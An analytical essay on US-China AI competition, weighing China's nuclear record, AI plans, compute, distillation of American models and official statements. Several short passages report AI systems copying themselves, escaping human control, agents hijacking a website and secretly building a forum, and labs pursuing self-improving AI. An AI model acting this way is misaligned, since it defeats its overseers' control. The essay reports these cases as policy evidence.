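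People who assume China would cheat usually treat cheating as a fixed trait. If China mostly adapts to its circumstances, its compliance depends on the terms of the agreement and how well others can check it, both of which negotiators can influence. But Americans would also have to expect Beijing to reconsider complying if it gained a lead in AI, as the parabellum outlook predicts.

### From a small nuclear force to a large one

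China promised never to use nuclear weapons first on the day it exploded its first bomb, in October 1964. For decades it kept a small force, even after it could afford a much larger one, and didn't try to match the tens of thousands of warheads the superpowers built. As recently as 2020 the Pentagon estimated China's stockpile in the low 200s. This record is hard to reconcile with the idea that Beijing will join any race Washington starts.

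In 2021, analysts studying commercial satellite images found hundreds of new missile silos under construction in China's northern and western deserts. In its December 2025 report, the Pentagon put China's stockpile in the low 600s of nuclear warheads through 2024 and expected it to pass 1,000 by 2030. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) still gave a figure of more than 600 in November, compared with more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. A forecast of China's 2024 arsenal based on its restraint up to 2018 would have been far too low.

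China's nuclear expansion did not break any promise about numbers, because China had never accepted a limit on its arsenal. But Beijing has changed its conditions for accepting one. In 1982 it offered to join disarmament talks once the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to halve their arsenals. The United States and Russia have since cut theirs by far more than half, and Beijing now wants further drastic cuts first.

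Scholars disagree about why the build-up began. Henrik Hiim, Taylor Fravel and Magnus Trøan argued in 2023 that China feared it could no longer retaliate after an American attack, because American missile defences, sensors and precise conventional weapons had improved. Other analysts think Beijing wants to deter the United States from defending Taiwan. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment argues that Xi and those around him believe a larger arsenal will make Washington accept China's rise, though they have no detailed military plan for using it.

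New silos are consistent with all three explanations, so evidence about where the build-up stops would do more to distinguish them. A government that only wanted to be sure of retaliating could stop well short of the American total, while one seeking status might continue until it reached that total. Which explanation is right also matters for AI, because American reassurance could influence a government that fears attack but might do little to change the plans of one that wants leverage over Taiwan.

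### Why a weaker power hides its weapons

China has consistently rejected three-way talks on reducing nuclear weapons because its arsenal is much smaller than the American and Russian ones, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). It dislikes inspection for a similar reason, since a small arsenal is easier to destroy once an enemy knows where it is. Suppose a country has 20 mobile missiles that could be at any of 200 sites. An enemy that fires two warheads at each site needs 400 warheads to be confident of destroying all the missiles. If inspectors reveal which 20 sites hold the missiles, and the missiles stay there, the enemy needs only 40.

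The United States can let inspectors visit its silos because its submarines would survive an attack. A country with fewer weapons relies partly on secrecy to ensure that enough of them would survive. China may therefore become more willing to accept inspections as its arsenal grows, although it would then have more weapons to limit.

But a government that planned to cheat would also refuse inspectors and say it feared an attack. China's refusal is therefore only weak evidence of bad faith, and its stated fear does little to show good faith. Refusing checks that revealed nothing useful to an attacker would be stronger evidence of bad faith.

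### Agreed words and later remarks

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Presidents Xi and Biden affirmed the need for humans to control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their own records of the meeting, so neither can easily deny it. But they did not define human control or provide any way to verify it, and neither is known to have wanted a machine to make that decision. The statement shows that the two governments can agree on some language about AI, but it is weak evidence of whether China would accept a limit on something it wanted to do.

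The 2026 meetings left a less consistent record. In May, Trump and Xi endorsed "strategic stability" in Beijing, but the two governments meant different things by it, according to Liu's comparison of their accounts in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*. In September, during Xi's visit to the United States, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had agreed to make good use of AI dialogue mechanisms and to work together to prevent the misuse of AI (Guangming Online, *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship*, 2026).

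The American and Chinese accounts differ even in vocabulary. The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Two months later, China's official English report of their next meeting still used "artificial intelligence".

At that meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin, and the three issued a joint declaration. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) gives the full text. The leaders repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The declaration sets no date or limits and does not mention AI.

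AI did come up when Trump and Xi met separately. According to China's record of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should communicate more about AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control. Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that Wang had said much the same in October and had also called for the two countries to discuss global rules. The record of the Trump-Xi meeting presents Xi's remarks on AI as his proposal and mentions no agreement on military AI.

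The claim that Trump and Xi reached an understanding on AI comes from American remarks. Reuters reported Trump as saying that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails for AI were good. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further on CNBC, saying the presidents had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes and that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These are different rules, since a ship's defences that automatically shoot down missiles would break the first but perhaps not the second. Neither government has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

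Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described. But if a Chinese drone later attacked a ship without human approval, Beijing could say it had never accepted such a rule, and Washington would have no shared text to cite. Similarly, Xi said at a 2015 press conference with Obama that China did not intend to militarise the Spratly Islands, and many Americans now cite the weapons China put there as a broken promise. His statement was misleading at best, but it was a spoken remark, whereas both governments had recorded the hacking pledge they announced that day.

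### The American record as Beijing sees it

Chinese officials also accuse the United States of breaking promises. In a 1982 communiqué the United States said it intended to reduce its arms sales to Taiwan gradually. Ten years later it approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to the island. American officials say the reduction always depended on China pursuing a peaceful solution, but Beijing considered the sale a breach. Some analysts think China sent missile parts to Pakistan partly in retaliation. The dispute still obstructs arms control. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear talks with Washington over more recent sales to Taiwan.

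China has also been falsely accused. In 1993 the United States said that a Chinese cargo ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Beijing eventually let inspectors search it in a Saudi port. They found none, and Washington refused to apologise. Six years later American newspapers reported that American intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on its government. A Chinese general who worried that inspectors might be spies could cite this precedent. Congress has been wary of inspectors too. Its law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds.

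The United States has also left agreements that other parties wanted to keep. In 2002 it withdrew from the treaty limiting missile defences, and Chinese experts now give those defences as one of the main reasons China needs more warheads. In 2018 it left the nuclear deal with Iran, which China had helped to negotiate, although international inspectors had repeatedly found Iran within the deal's limits. In 2025 the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. Talks on AI have not stopped new American restrictions either. AsiaOne reported that the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

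Most of these American decisions were legal, and the missile defence treaty allowed withdrawal on six months' notice. Secretly violating an agreement is worse than openly leaving it, because the other side gets no warning. But inspections can only detect cheating, not prevent withdrawal, and Beijing has at least as much reason to fear that a future president will withdraw as that the United States will cheat. If China slowed its AI development in return for access to chips, it could lose that access after the next American election and be unable to recover the lost time. Its negotiators would therefore want protection against American withdrawal, even if they intended to keep every promise.

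## Evidence from China's AI policy, spending and laboratories

China has never agreed to limit how fast it develops AI, so its conduct shows how fast it wants to go, or at least how fast it can. A government racing to superintelligence would probably behave much as the United States did when it built the atomic bomb. It would make AGI a target in its plans, put one body in charge, gather its best chips at a few sites and keep its best models secret. China has run such projects before. *Artificial Intelligence and Authority* (Liu and Tan, 2026) describes how Mao's government mobilised the whole state to build nuclear weapons, missiles and submarines.

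A country can also race without a central project. The US government has none, but American companies race one another. Chinese companies could do the same while their government supplied power, chips and money, so the companies' behaviour matters as well as the state's plans.

### AGI in the national plans

The State Council, China's cabinet, published a national AI plan in July 2017. According to the OECD's summary, *National New Generation AI Plan*, China was to catch up with its competitors by 2020, lead the world in some fields of AI by 2025 and become the main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The plan shows an ambition to lead, but its target for 2030 was an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan rather than a machine with particular abilities. George Washington University's *China AI Strategy* lists the plan's four principles, which include concentrating resources on major projects, but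 also relying on the market and sharing research openly.

The AI Plus initiative of August 2025 is mainly about using AI. Its goal is to integrate AI across 90 percent of the economy by 2030, according to VandeHei's *Inside China's mind on AI* (2026).

AGI appears more openly in China's five-year plan for 2026–30, which the legislature adopted in March 2026. In Euclera's English translation, the government promises to encourage work on AI agents, robots and other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI." Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* calls this the first explicit reference to AGI in a major Chinese national policy document.

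The passage gives no date or budget for reaching AGI. The planners used much stronger language about computer chips, promising "unconventional measures" to achieve "decisive breakthroughs". They promised only feasibility studies for very large computing clusters. They were bolder in a list of frontier research that also includes nuclear fusion and a deep-sea station, where they wrote that China would "build a brain-inspired general intelligence system", but again gave no date.

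The Chinese phrase translated as AGI does not necessarily mean what Americans mean by the term, according to AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). In an online discussion titled *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5 year plan*, one reader argued for translating it as "general-purpose" AI, which can do many kinds of task but need not do them better than people.

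Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy* makes the strongest case that China's government is already seriously pursuing AGI. In 2020 the city of Beijing and the national science ministry backed a new institute for general AI. In 2023 the city adopted measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI", and Shanghai and the province of Anhui later started their own programmes. The 2026 national plan uses wording close to that of the city's 2023 measures, which supports Jamestown's account of AGI rising from local to national policy. Jamestown also counts putting AI into factories as part of the pursuit, because it brings growth and political support while researchers work on more general systems.

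This is plausible, but the article often treats work on large models and AI agents as work on AGI. It acknowledges that Xi Jinping did not use the term in a 2018 speech, but infers an ambition to build AGI from his call for breakthroughs at the frontier. It also cites a 2023 contest in Anhui that attracted more than 300 teams, but the contest was for applications of "general AI", which sounds more like general-purpose software than an attempt to build superhuman machines. If both frontier research and factory software count as pursuing AGI, almost no Chinese AI policy could be evidence against the claim.

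### Money and computing power

Private investment in AI in 2025 was $258.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford figures reported by Futurism. That ratio of about 21 to one exaggerates the gap because it leaves out government money. Meta-Guide's *China's Accelerated Rise in AI Power and Global Competition* cites a Bank of America projection that Chinese capital spending on AI would total 600–700 billion yuan in 2025 (very roughly $90 billion), with up to 400 billion yuan from the government.

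American companies still spend far more. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told Congress that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a total of $650 billion in 2026. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, puts China's planned investment in AI computing at $532 billion over five years, which, if correct, is less than those four companies planned to spend in 2026 alone.

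China's computing power is growing quickly from this lower base. In June 2026 it reached 2,185 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second), 177 percent more than a year earlier, according to the Russian site ServerNews. TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) reports the industry ministry's target for 2030, which would require growth of only about 40 percent a year. A government racing to build superintelligence would be unlikely to plan such a slowdown, though the ministry may have chosen a target it expects to beat.

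The gap is also large at individual sites. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, studied one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, for the research group Epoch AI. They used satellite images of its cooling equipment to estimate how much power its computers could use, and Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside. They concluded that the site has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

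Cottier and Bye's estimate is uncertain, with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3 to 12 percent of Colossus 2. They found two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. But even the top of the range leaves a large gap, and they expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

### The case that China is running other races

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025) that the race to AGI is between American companies. They point out that China's leaders had not made AGI a national priority or target, and that there were no signs of a major investment in a project like the Manhattan Project. When Chinese models began to match Western ones in 2024, the government responded by promoting the use of AI across the economy.

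The five-year plan came out six months after their article and slightly weakens their argument, since AGI now has a place in national policy. But the plan only promises to explore AGI, which is well short of setting a target. Their point about the government's response to DeepSeek's success is stronger, because a government that wanted AGI could have responded by funding bigger models.

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) takes the middle position that Chinese developers are racing, but toward other goals. Chan's testimony describes three of these races: making models cheaper to run, getting more people to use them, and putting AI into robots, cars and other machines. More than half of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 were in China, according to VandeHei.

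Many Chinese laboratories also publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and run the models. By Chan's account, Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models. A government that expected AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage would have good reason to stop this, because each release gives rivals a working copy. But openness also suits a country that is behind. It wins users and takes business from American companies, and Beijing could end it if a Chinese laboratory took the lead.

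The armed forces are an exception to China's mostly civilian AI effort. In the five-year plan, the government gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, which relies on AI, drones and networked information, according to Janes. Drones that can find their own targets would make China more dangerous in a war over Taiwan, but they do not require superintelligence. This is evidence of military competition, which would continue even if nobody were trying to build AGI.

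Kot (2025) argues in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* that Chinese companies are so closely tied to the state, and civilian industry to the military, that outsiders cannot tell what a technology is for. The United States once tried to block only sales that would help China's armed forces. As civilian and military uses became harder to tell apart, it restricted sales of advanced chips to the whole country. A security dilemma can therefore start when a Chinese laboratory working on factory robots alarms Washington without intending to.

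### Unwilling or unable

China's small data centres could mean that Beijing doesn't want superintelligence enough to pay for it, or that Beijing wants it badly but lacks the chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, and they blame export controls for limiting its growth. Because both explanations fit, the size of the data centres is weak evidence of what Beijing wants.

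China's response to an American slowdown would depend on which explanation is correct. A government with little interest in superintelligence might carry on as before, while one that only lacked chips would use the time to catch up.

The years before the export controls are weak evidence of China's intentions, because China has had almost no time with both easy access to the best chips and an obvious reason to race with them. Beijing did not build a central AGI project while Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's best chips, but that access ended in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

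Some of China's other races are also ambiguous evidence of whether it is seeking AGI. Chan says that Chinese laboratories work on efficiency largely out of necessity, but a laboratory that wanted AGI and had few chips would do the same. He also calls China's drive to make its own chips "Manhattan Project-like". That drive shows that Beijing can still mount a crash programme and has chosen to do so for chips, but a government that wanted AGI later would also sensibly start with chips. Chan says that two rounds of American restrictions greatly accelerated the effort, so at least part of it is a response to Washington.

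Choices that export controls leave open to Beijing are more informative.

| What to watch | If Beijing has little interest in superintelligence | If it wants superintelligence but lacks chips | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of scarce chips | Spreads them among many users | Pools them for one or two laboratories | Mostly spread, with larger sites planned |
| American chips on offer | Limits purchases to help Chinese chipmakers | Buys as many as it can | Chinese buyers avoid some chips they could license |
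| Growing supply of Chinese chips | Uses them mainly for services and factories | Uses them mainly to train larger models | Too early to tell |
| Models close to the American frontier | Lets laboratories publish them | Keeps them secret | Many still published |

The first row gives the best evidence so far, because export controls limit how many chips China has but not how it allocates them. Cottier and Bye report that Huawei had sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, and that each has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100. Together they would equal about 690,000 H100s, only around 60 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, so a shortage of chips explains much of the gap between Colossus 2 and Horinger. But that total is also more than eight times the capacity of Horinger, which holds about 11 percent of those chips, so Beijing could have concentrated far more of its computing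 power than it has.

This is stronger evidence against a central project than against a race among companies. Seizing companies' chips would disrupt their business, and connecting hundreds of thousands of chips is difficult. However, chips may become more concentrated. ServerNews reports plans for clusters of 100,000 chips, and Hart mentions a reported plan by DeepSeek to install 160,000 Huawei chips at a new site in Inner Mongolia.

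China's reluctance to buy American chips also suggests that speed is not Beijing's first priority. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. Hart writes that Chinese buyers now avoid American chips even when licences are available. A government in a hurry would take every chip it could get. Beijing might still be preparing for a long race, however, and refusing the chips to avoid depending on a supplier that Washington could cut off.

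Chinese companies seem more eager for computing power than their government is. An October report by ServerNews estimates that the foreign computing power they use through cloud services is equivalent to about 1 million H100s in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. They may need much of it to serve customers rather than to train new models, but their use of it shows that they want far more than they can get at home. A lack of chips therefore explains more about what the laboratories do than about the government's emphasis on adoption, which looks more like a choice.

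Beijing's response to new American restrictions may soon provide a better test. In November 2026 Washington and the American laboratories moved to stop Chinese companies from using smuggled chips, rented foreign chips and the outputs of American models, according to the newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026). If Beijing pools domestic chips for its best laboratory, that would be good evidence that it cares about the frontier. If it lets the laboratories fall behind while the AI Plus programme continues, the case that it isn't racing would be much stronger.

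### Training on American models

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is one way to get around a shortage of chips. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train an Alibaba model. This example comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 documents, published in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026).

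In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies describe millions of requests to these models, many sent through resellers that hid their origin. They call distillation the core of the companies' strategy and say that the Chinese government was likely aware of it.

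Chinese officials reply that distillation is a standard technique. AsiaOne reports that at talks in July they said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments. CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry said the same month that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, but using resellers to get around a company's restrictions is not a standard research method.

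The accusation is less precise about how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek used to train R1, which it released in January 2025. Both American models came out later that year, so they could have contributed only to updated versions of R1. An American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. But two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, and Chan agrees that it does not fully explain their progress.

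Like small data centres, distillation fits more than one motive. A laboratory racing to AGI with too few chips would distil, and so would a company that wanted a cheap model for a factory. Government documents that encourage distillation emphasise cheaper AI for manufacturing and contain no instruction to distil American models. The skills the companies sought could help distinguish the motives. According to the agencies, Alibaba wanted customer service and software engineering skills, while Moonshot wanted mathematics and software engineering. Customer service suggests a commercial motive. Mathematics and programming are useful to businesses but also help researchers build better AI.

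Distillation is also relevant to how China would respond to American restraint. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on distillation too much could leave developers dependent on breakthroughs elsewhere. If the American official is right that distillation is the main reason for China's progress, this supports Kokotajlo's view that slowing America would also slow China. People who cite distillation as proof that China is racing weaken the claim that it would race ahead during a pause. That claim is stronger if Chinese progress rests mostly on original research.

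The campaigns are weaker evidence of whether Beijing would keep an agreement, because the companies broke other companies' terms of use, not a promise by their government. But their use of resellers shows that Chinese developers can hide some of what they do, and that Beijing has not made much effort to stop them.

### Confucian order and ordinary politics

Some writers explain China's approach to AI by its culture. In an essay for Asia Times, Jan Krikke argues that Confucianism leads China to judge technology by its contribution to social harmony, while Legalism, an ancient doctrine of strict laws and punishments, supplies the means of control. He cites rules from 2022 that require companies to register their recommendation algorithms with the authorities. Liu and Tan attribute China's AI policy to a tradition of expecting a wise ruler to lead people towards an ideal society. They conclude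 that "inward-looking self-actualization" drives the policy more than a desire for global dominance.

If either account is right, China may have a lasting reason to prefer useful, controllable AI to superintelligence. But a cultural explanation is useful only if it predicts something that political interests and power do not. Any one-party state would want to control a technology that spreads information, whatever its philosophical tradition. Russia has no Confucian tradition, but its government also tries to control the internet. Taiwan, Japan and South Korea share much of China's Confucian heritage, but none gives a ruling party comparable power over AI.

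Culture also changes too slowly to explain the reversals in Chinese policy. Bequelin (2026), in *Shooting the Suns*, notes that Mao's campaigns persecuted scientists and closed universities, and that Deng Xiaoping then made science central to development. The government encouraged Alibaba for years before cracking down on it. Krikke interprets this as a pattern in which the state lets private power grow and then restores order. Since he does not say when the state will step in, his account fits both the encouragement and the crackdown.

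Economic pressures explain the details of China's AI policy better than Confucian harmony does. According to VandeHei, China's population has shrunk for four years in a row, and youth unemployment is about 19 percent. A government with those problems would want robots to replace missing workers, but it would also worry about AI taking jobs from young people. The five-year plan reflects both concerns. In Euclera's translation, the planners propose robots for "sectors facing labor shortages", and according to AI Safety in China, the plan repeatedly mentions AI's effect on employment.

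Bequelin gives a historical explanation that does not rely on ancient philosophy. Chinese people associate science with China's recovery from poverty and foreign aggression, and the Party needs to keep control of a fast-changing society. This explanation is easier to connect to present policy because China's current leaders lived through the reforms that began in 1978. Culture may still affect how the Party justifies its policies or how readily the public accepts them.

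How long we should expect China's present priorities to last depends on what explains them. An ancient preference for order might lead Beijing to avoid superintelligence indefinitely, but a government that mainly wants growth, workers and political control could change course much sooner if it became convinced that AGI would provide all three and that the Party could control the technology.

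## Evidence from Chinese statements, interviews and surveys about AI

One assumption behind race narratives is that China's leaders think AGI is near and will be decisive. They could believe one without the other. They could also believe that very capable AI might escape human control. Leaders who thought AGI was near, decisive and controllable would have a strong reason to race for it, but if they doubted that anyone could control it, they would have a reason to want every country to stop.

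Some Chinese statements are much better evidence of these beliefs than others. Xi Jinping and the Politburo would decide whether to race or sign an agreement. Ministers carry out their decisions, Party journals explain them, and university advisers try to influence them. Company heads know more about the technology but don't control state policy, and the public has the least say.

### What Xi has said

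Xi has talked for years about controlling AI. In October 2018 he told a Politburo study session, where leaders discuss a subject in depth, that China must prevent AI's potential risks and keep it safe, reliable and controllable. A review in the magazine of China's cyberspace regulator quotes this remark and a stronger one from a session in early 2026, when he listed technology getting out of control among the new risks officials should prepare for.

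In July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi said countries must ensure that AI "always remains under human control", in the translation in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. He also called for AI to be a "trusted tool" and compared it to a fine horse that should run fast and steadily. Xinhua explained that making AI trustworthy did not mean putting shackles on its development.

In these remarks, Xi did not predict when AGI will arrive or say that the first country to build it will dominate the others. He clearly thinks AI is important, but a leader could say the same about a technology he expected to transform industry over several decades. His remarks are better evidence that he worries about losing control of AI than that he expects a decisive victory from it.

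Xi may think AGI matters more than his public statements suggest. If the Politburo had concluded that AGI would decide China's rivalry with America, it would have good reason to keep this quiet to avoid alarming Washington. But it would still have to tell the officials who allocate chips and money, and they would probably concentrate chips in a few projects. China's chips remain mostly spread among many users, which is some evidence against the idea that the Politburo has secretly reached this conclusion.

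### The security minister and the regulator

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published a long essay on AI on 13 September 2026. In Cowhig's English translation, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), Chen calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers". Summarising Xi's guidance, he writes that China should treat AI as a strategic industry, mobilise national resources and emphasise practical applications.

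Chen then lists six risks, which the Chinese financial site JRJ summarises in the original language:

- Hostile forces could use deepfakes and automated accounts to threaten the Party's political security.
- American models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber could make attacks on China's infrastructure cheaper and easier.
- Foreign spies could use AI to collect secrets, and Chinese users could leak them by giving sensitive data to foreign AI products.
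- Countries with a lead in AI could use export controls and closed systems to hold others back.
- Opaque algorithms and automated decisions could disrupt the way China governs society.
- AI could transform warfare, giving the initiative to whoever can use algorithms to see, judge and strike more precisely.

The sixth risk comes closest to the belief that AI will be decisive. Chen's example is the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, in which he says AI began to move from a supporting role to a key one. He had made a similar point in the Party journal Qiushi in April, writing of AI's "tremendous impact" on future warfare and human civilisation, according to Trivium China (2026). But he is describing AI that helps soldiers find targets and make decisions, which armies already have, and he could believe that such systems win battles without expecting superintelligence.

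Catherine Thorbecke points out in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that Chen's essay does not mention human extinction. The omission may partly reflect his job as security minister, which includes stopping spies and subversion. But his ministry has paid some attention to runaway AI. Four days after the essay appeared, China News Service reported that the ministry had released details of AI agents that "hijacked" a website and secretly built an "underground forum".

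China's cyberspace regulator has been more explicit about losing control of AI. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report, describes two safety frameworks published under the regulator's guidance. The first, from September 2024, said that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. The second, a year later, added that this could follow a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence. An expert commentary on the regulator's website later mentioned risks to human survival.

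The frameworks show that Chinese officials have considered something like an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, but not that they expect one soon. Governments also plan for earthquakes and epidemics that they think are unlikely in any given year.

### The Qiushi essay

On 16 November 2026, Qiushi, an official Chinese publication, ran an essay by Qing Yuan (2026) on the challenges of governing AI globally. Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals humans did not expect and might even threaten human survival.

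The warning is one sentence in a paragraph that also covers faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and weapons that could escalate a conflict by mistake. Qing Yuan then discusses inequality between rich and poor countries and later complains about export controls and exclusive clubs of countries.

The essay recommends better safety testing, emergency response systems, red lines and help for developing countries, and says that regulators should leave industry room to experiment. It does not call for a pause, slower development or a limit on computing power. Because the great powers distrust one another, Qing Yuan suggests starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, none of which would limit the frontier models that supposedly threaten human survival.

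There is some dispute over Qing Yuan's term *zhineng baofa*, which can mean an eruption or outbreak of intelligence. According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), some Chinese readers understand it more loosely, as a burst of progress. A Sina Finance column from August 2026 used a different term, *zhineng baozha*, a literal translation of "intelligence explosion". But the rest of Qing Yuan's sentence describes AI developing its own goals and endangering humanity, which suggests that Qing Yuan meant an intelligence explosion in the technical sense.

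Readers also disagree about whether the essay signals a change in policy. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment calls it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, but jacquesthibs notes that some may read it as the journal's own view. The byline gives no title or office for Qing Yuan, so readers cannot tell from it whether the essay signals a policy change.

Qiushi's website republished the passage almost word for word on 27 November, so the editors evidently stood by it, but this was an extract from the same essay and not independent evidence. The warning also fits the regulator's earlier frameworks, which makes it look less like an accident. However, a People's Daily article on 1 December opened with the familiar and much milder formula that AI must be safe and controllable. Much better evidence of a change would be Xi beginning to talk about human survival,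 or the idea appearing in a Politburo statement or a law.

Even if the essay reflects the leadership's view, it only partly supports the belief assumption. Qing Yuan treats an intelligence explosion as possible but gives no date, and describes it as a danger to everyone rather than an advantage for whichever country gets there first. Leaders who agreed would have a reason to want joint limits on AI, but they might still reject a particular limit, especially one that left America ahead.

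A July article on Qiushi's website, signed Zhong Yan, argues that the risk from AI is real but that refusing to develop it is not the answer. The article discusses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips, and cites the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that humans lose control completely. It blames American neglect of safety for the recent escape of OpenAI's agents.

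### Advisers who doubt the singularity

Di Dongsheng, a Renmin University professor who often talks to government officials, expressed scepticism about superintelligence in a September 2025 essay, translated as *China's AI Strategy*. He compares America's pursuit of superintelligence to a Daoist's search for immortality, and says China is training a skilled craftsman rather than waiting for a god. He thinks AI may keep getting closer to superintelligence without ever reaching it, and that the dream comforts American companies facing Chinese competition.

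Di still wants China to win. He recommends subsidies, cheap loans and diplomatic pressure to get other countries to adopt Chinese AI, even at a loss. A government that followed his advice would compete hard with America without believing in AGI. It might readily accept limits on superintelligence, since it would not expect to build it, but resist any limit on selling ordinary AI abroad.

Di wrote in his essay that some firms had found AI-written code less efficient overall than programmers' own work. A year later, AI was writing most of the code at leading American laboratories. Sceptics who based their views on what AI could do in 2025 may have changed their minds since, though Di may still doubt that a singularity will eventually occur.

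Others combine the two ways of thinking. Zhou Li (2026), in a September essay for a Beijing reading club, describes countries competing for the commanding heights of the future, but calls AI first of all a human-made tool. Earlier, in January, People's Daily published a conversation about superintelligence with Zeng Yi, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing. Superintelligence is therefore a familiar subject to the Party's readers, even if their leaders have not endorsed American predictions about it.

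### Laboratories that want AGI

The belief assumption is much better supported for the heads of Chinese AI companies than for Xi. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told investors at a closed meeting in May 2026 that he was devoted to building AGI, according to a leaked transcript that Thompson cites. A private remark is less likely than a public one to be aimed at foreign governments, but founders have reason to describe grand ambitions to investors.

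Several companies now talk about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI. As jacquesthibs reports, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". Thompson says that Chinese researchers are publishing more papers on "L5" AI, which could govern its own improvement without human help.

People can want AGI without believing that it will quickly lead to something far beyond human ability. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are starting to take AGI seriously, but not superintelligence. If so, they might work as hard as American companies while fearing the consequences much less.

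*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post in which Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek engineer, gave a more personal reason for continuing. He predicted that within a year AI would probably match his skill at writing the low-level code that makes models run efficiently. He felt he had to join the "cruel arms race" because he believed other companies would end his career even if he slowed down. He also said he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share the most advanced AI with everyone.

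Liu reasons much like the Americans who say they can't slow down unless China does. His reason would weaken if everyone slowed down together, so his post is evidence against the response assumption, though only for one engineer. It also shows that distrust of American companies can make Chinese researchers race even if they don't want to help their government dominate anyone.

These beliefs could reach China's leaders. Liang joined a meeting with Premier Li Qiang in January 2025, and the government depends on companies for much of its knowledge of frontier AI. But officials may discount claims from people who want money and chips, as one American intelligence official did when Sam Altman described a Chinese AGI project.

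### Strategists who admire American AI

Chinese military writers have long treated American AI as both a model and a threat. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a Lancaster University study, examines 140 articles from China's largest academic database, including every article from 1988 to 2022 with the Chinese words for both "intelligent" and "military" in its title. The study combines a reading of more than 800,000 characters with a software count of the most frequent words. Most of the writers were officers, defence engineers, policy analysts or academics.

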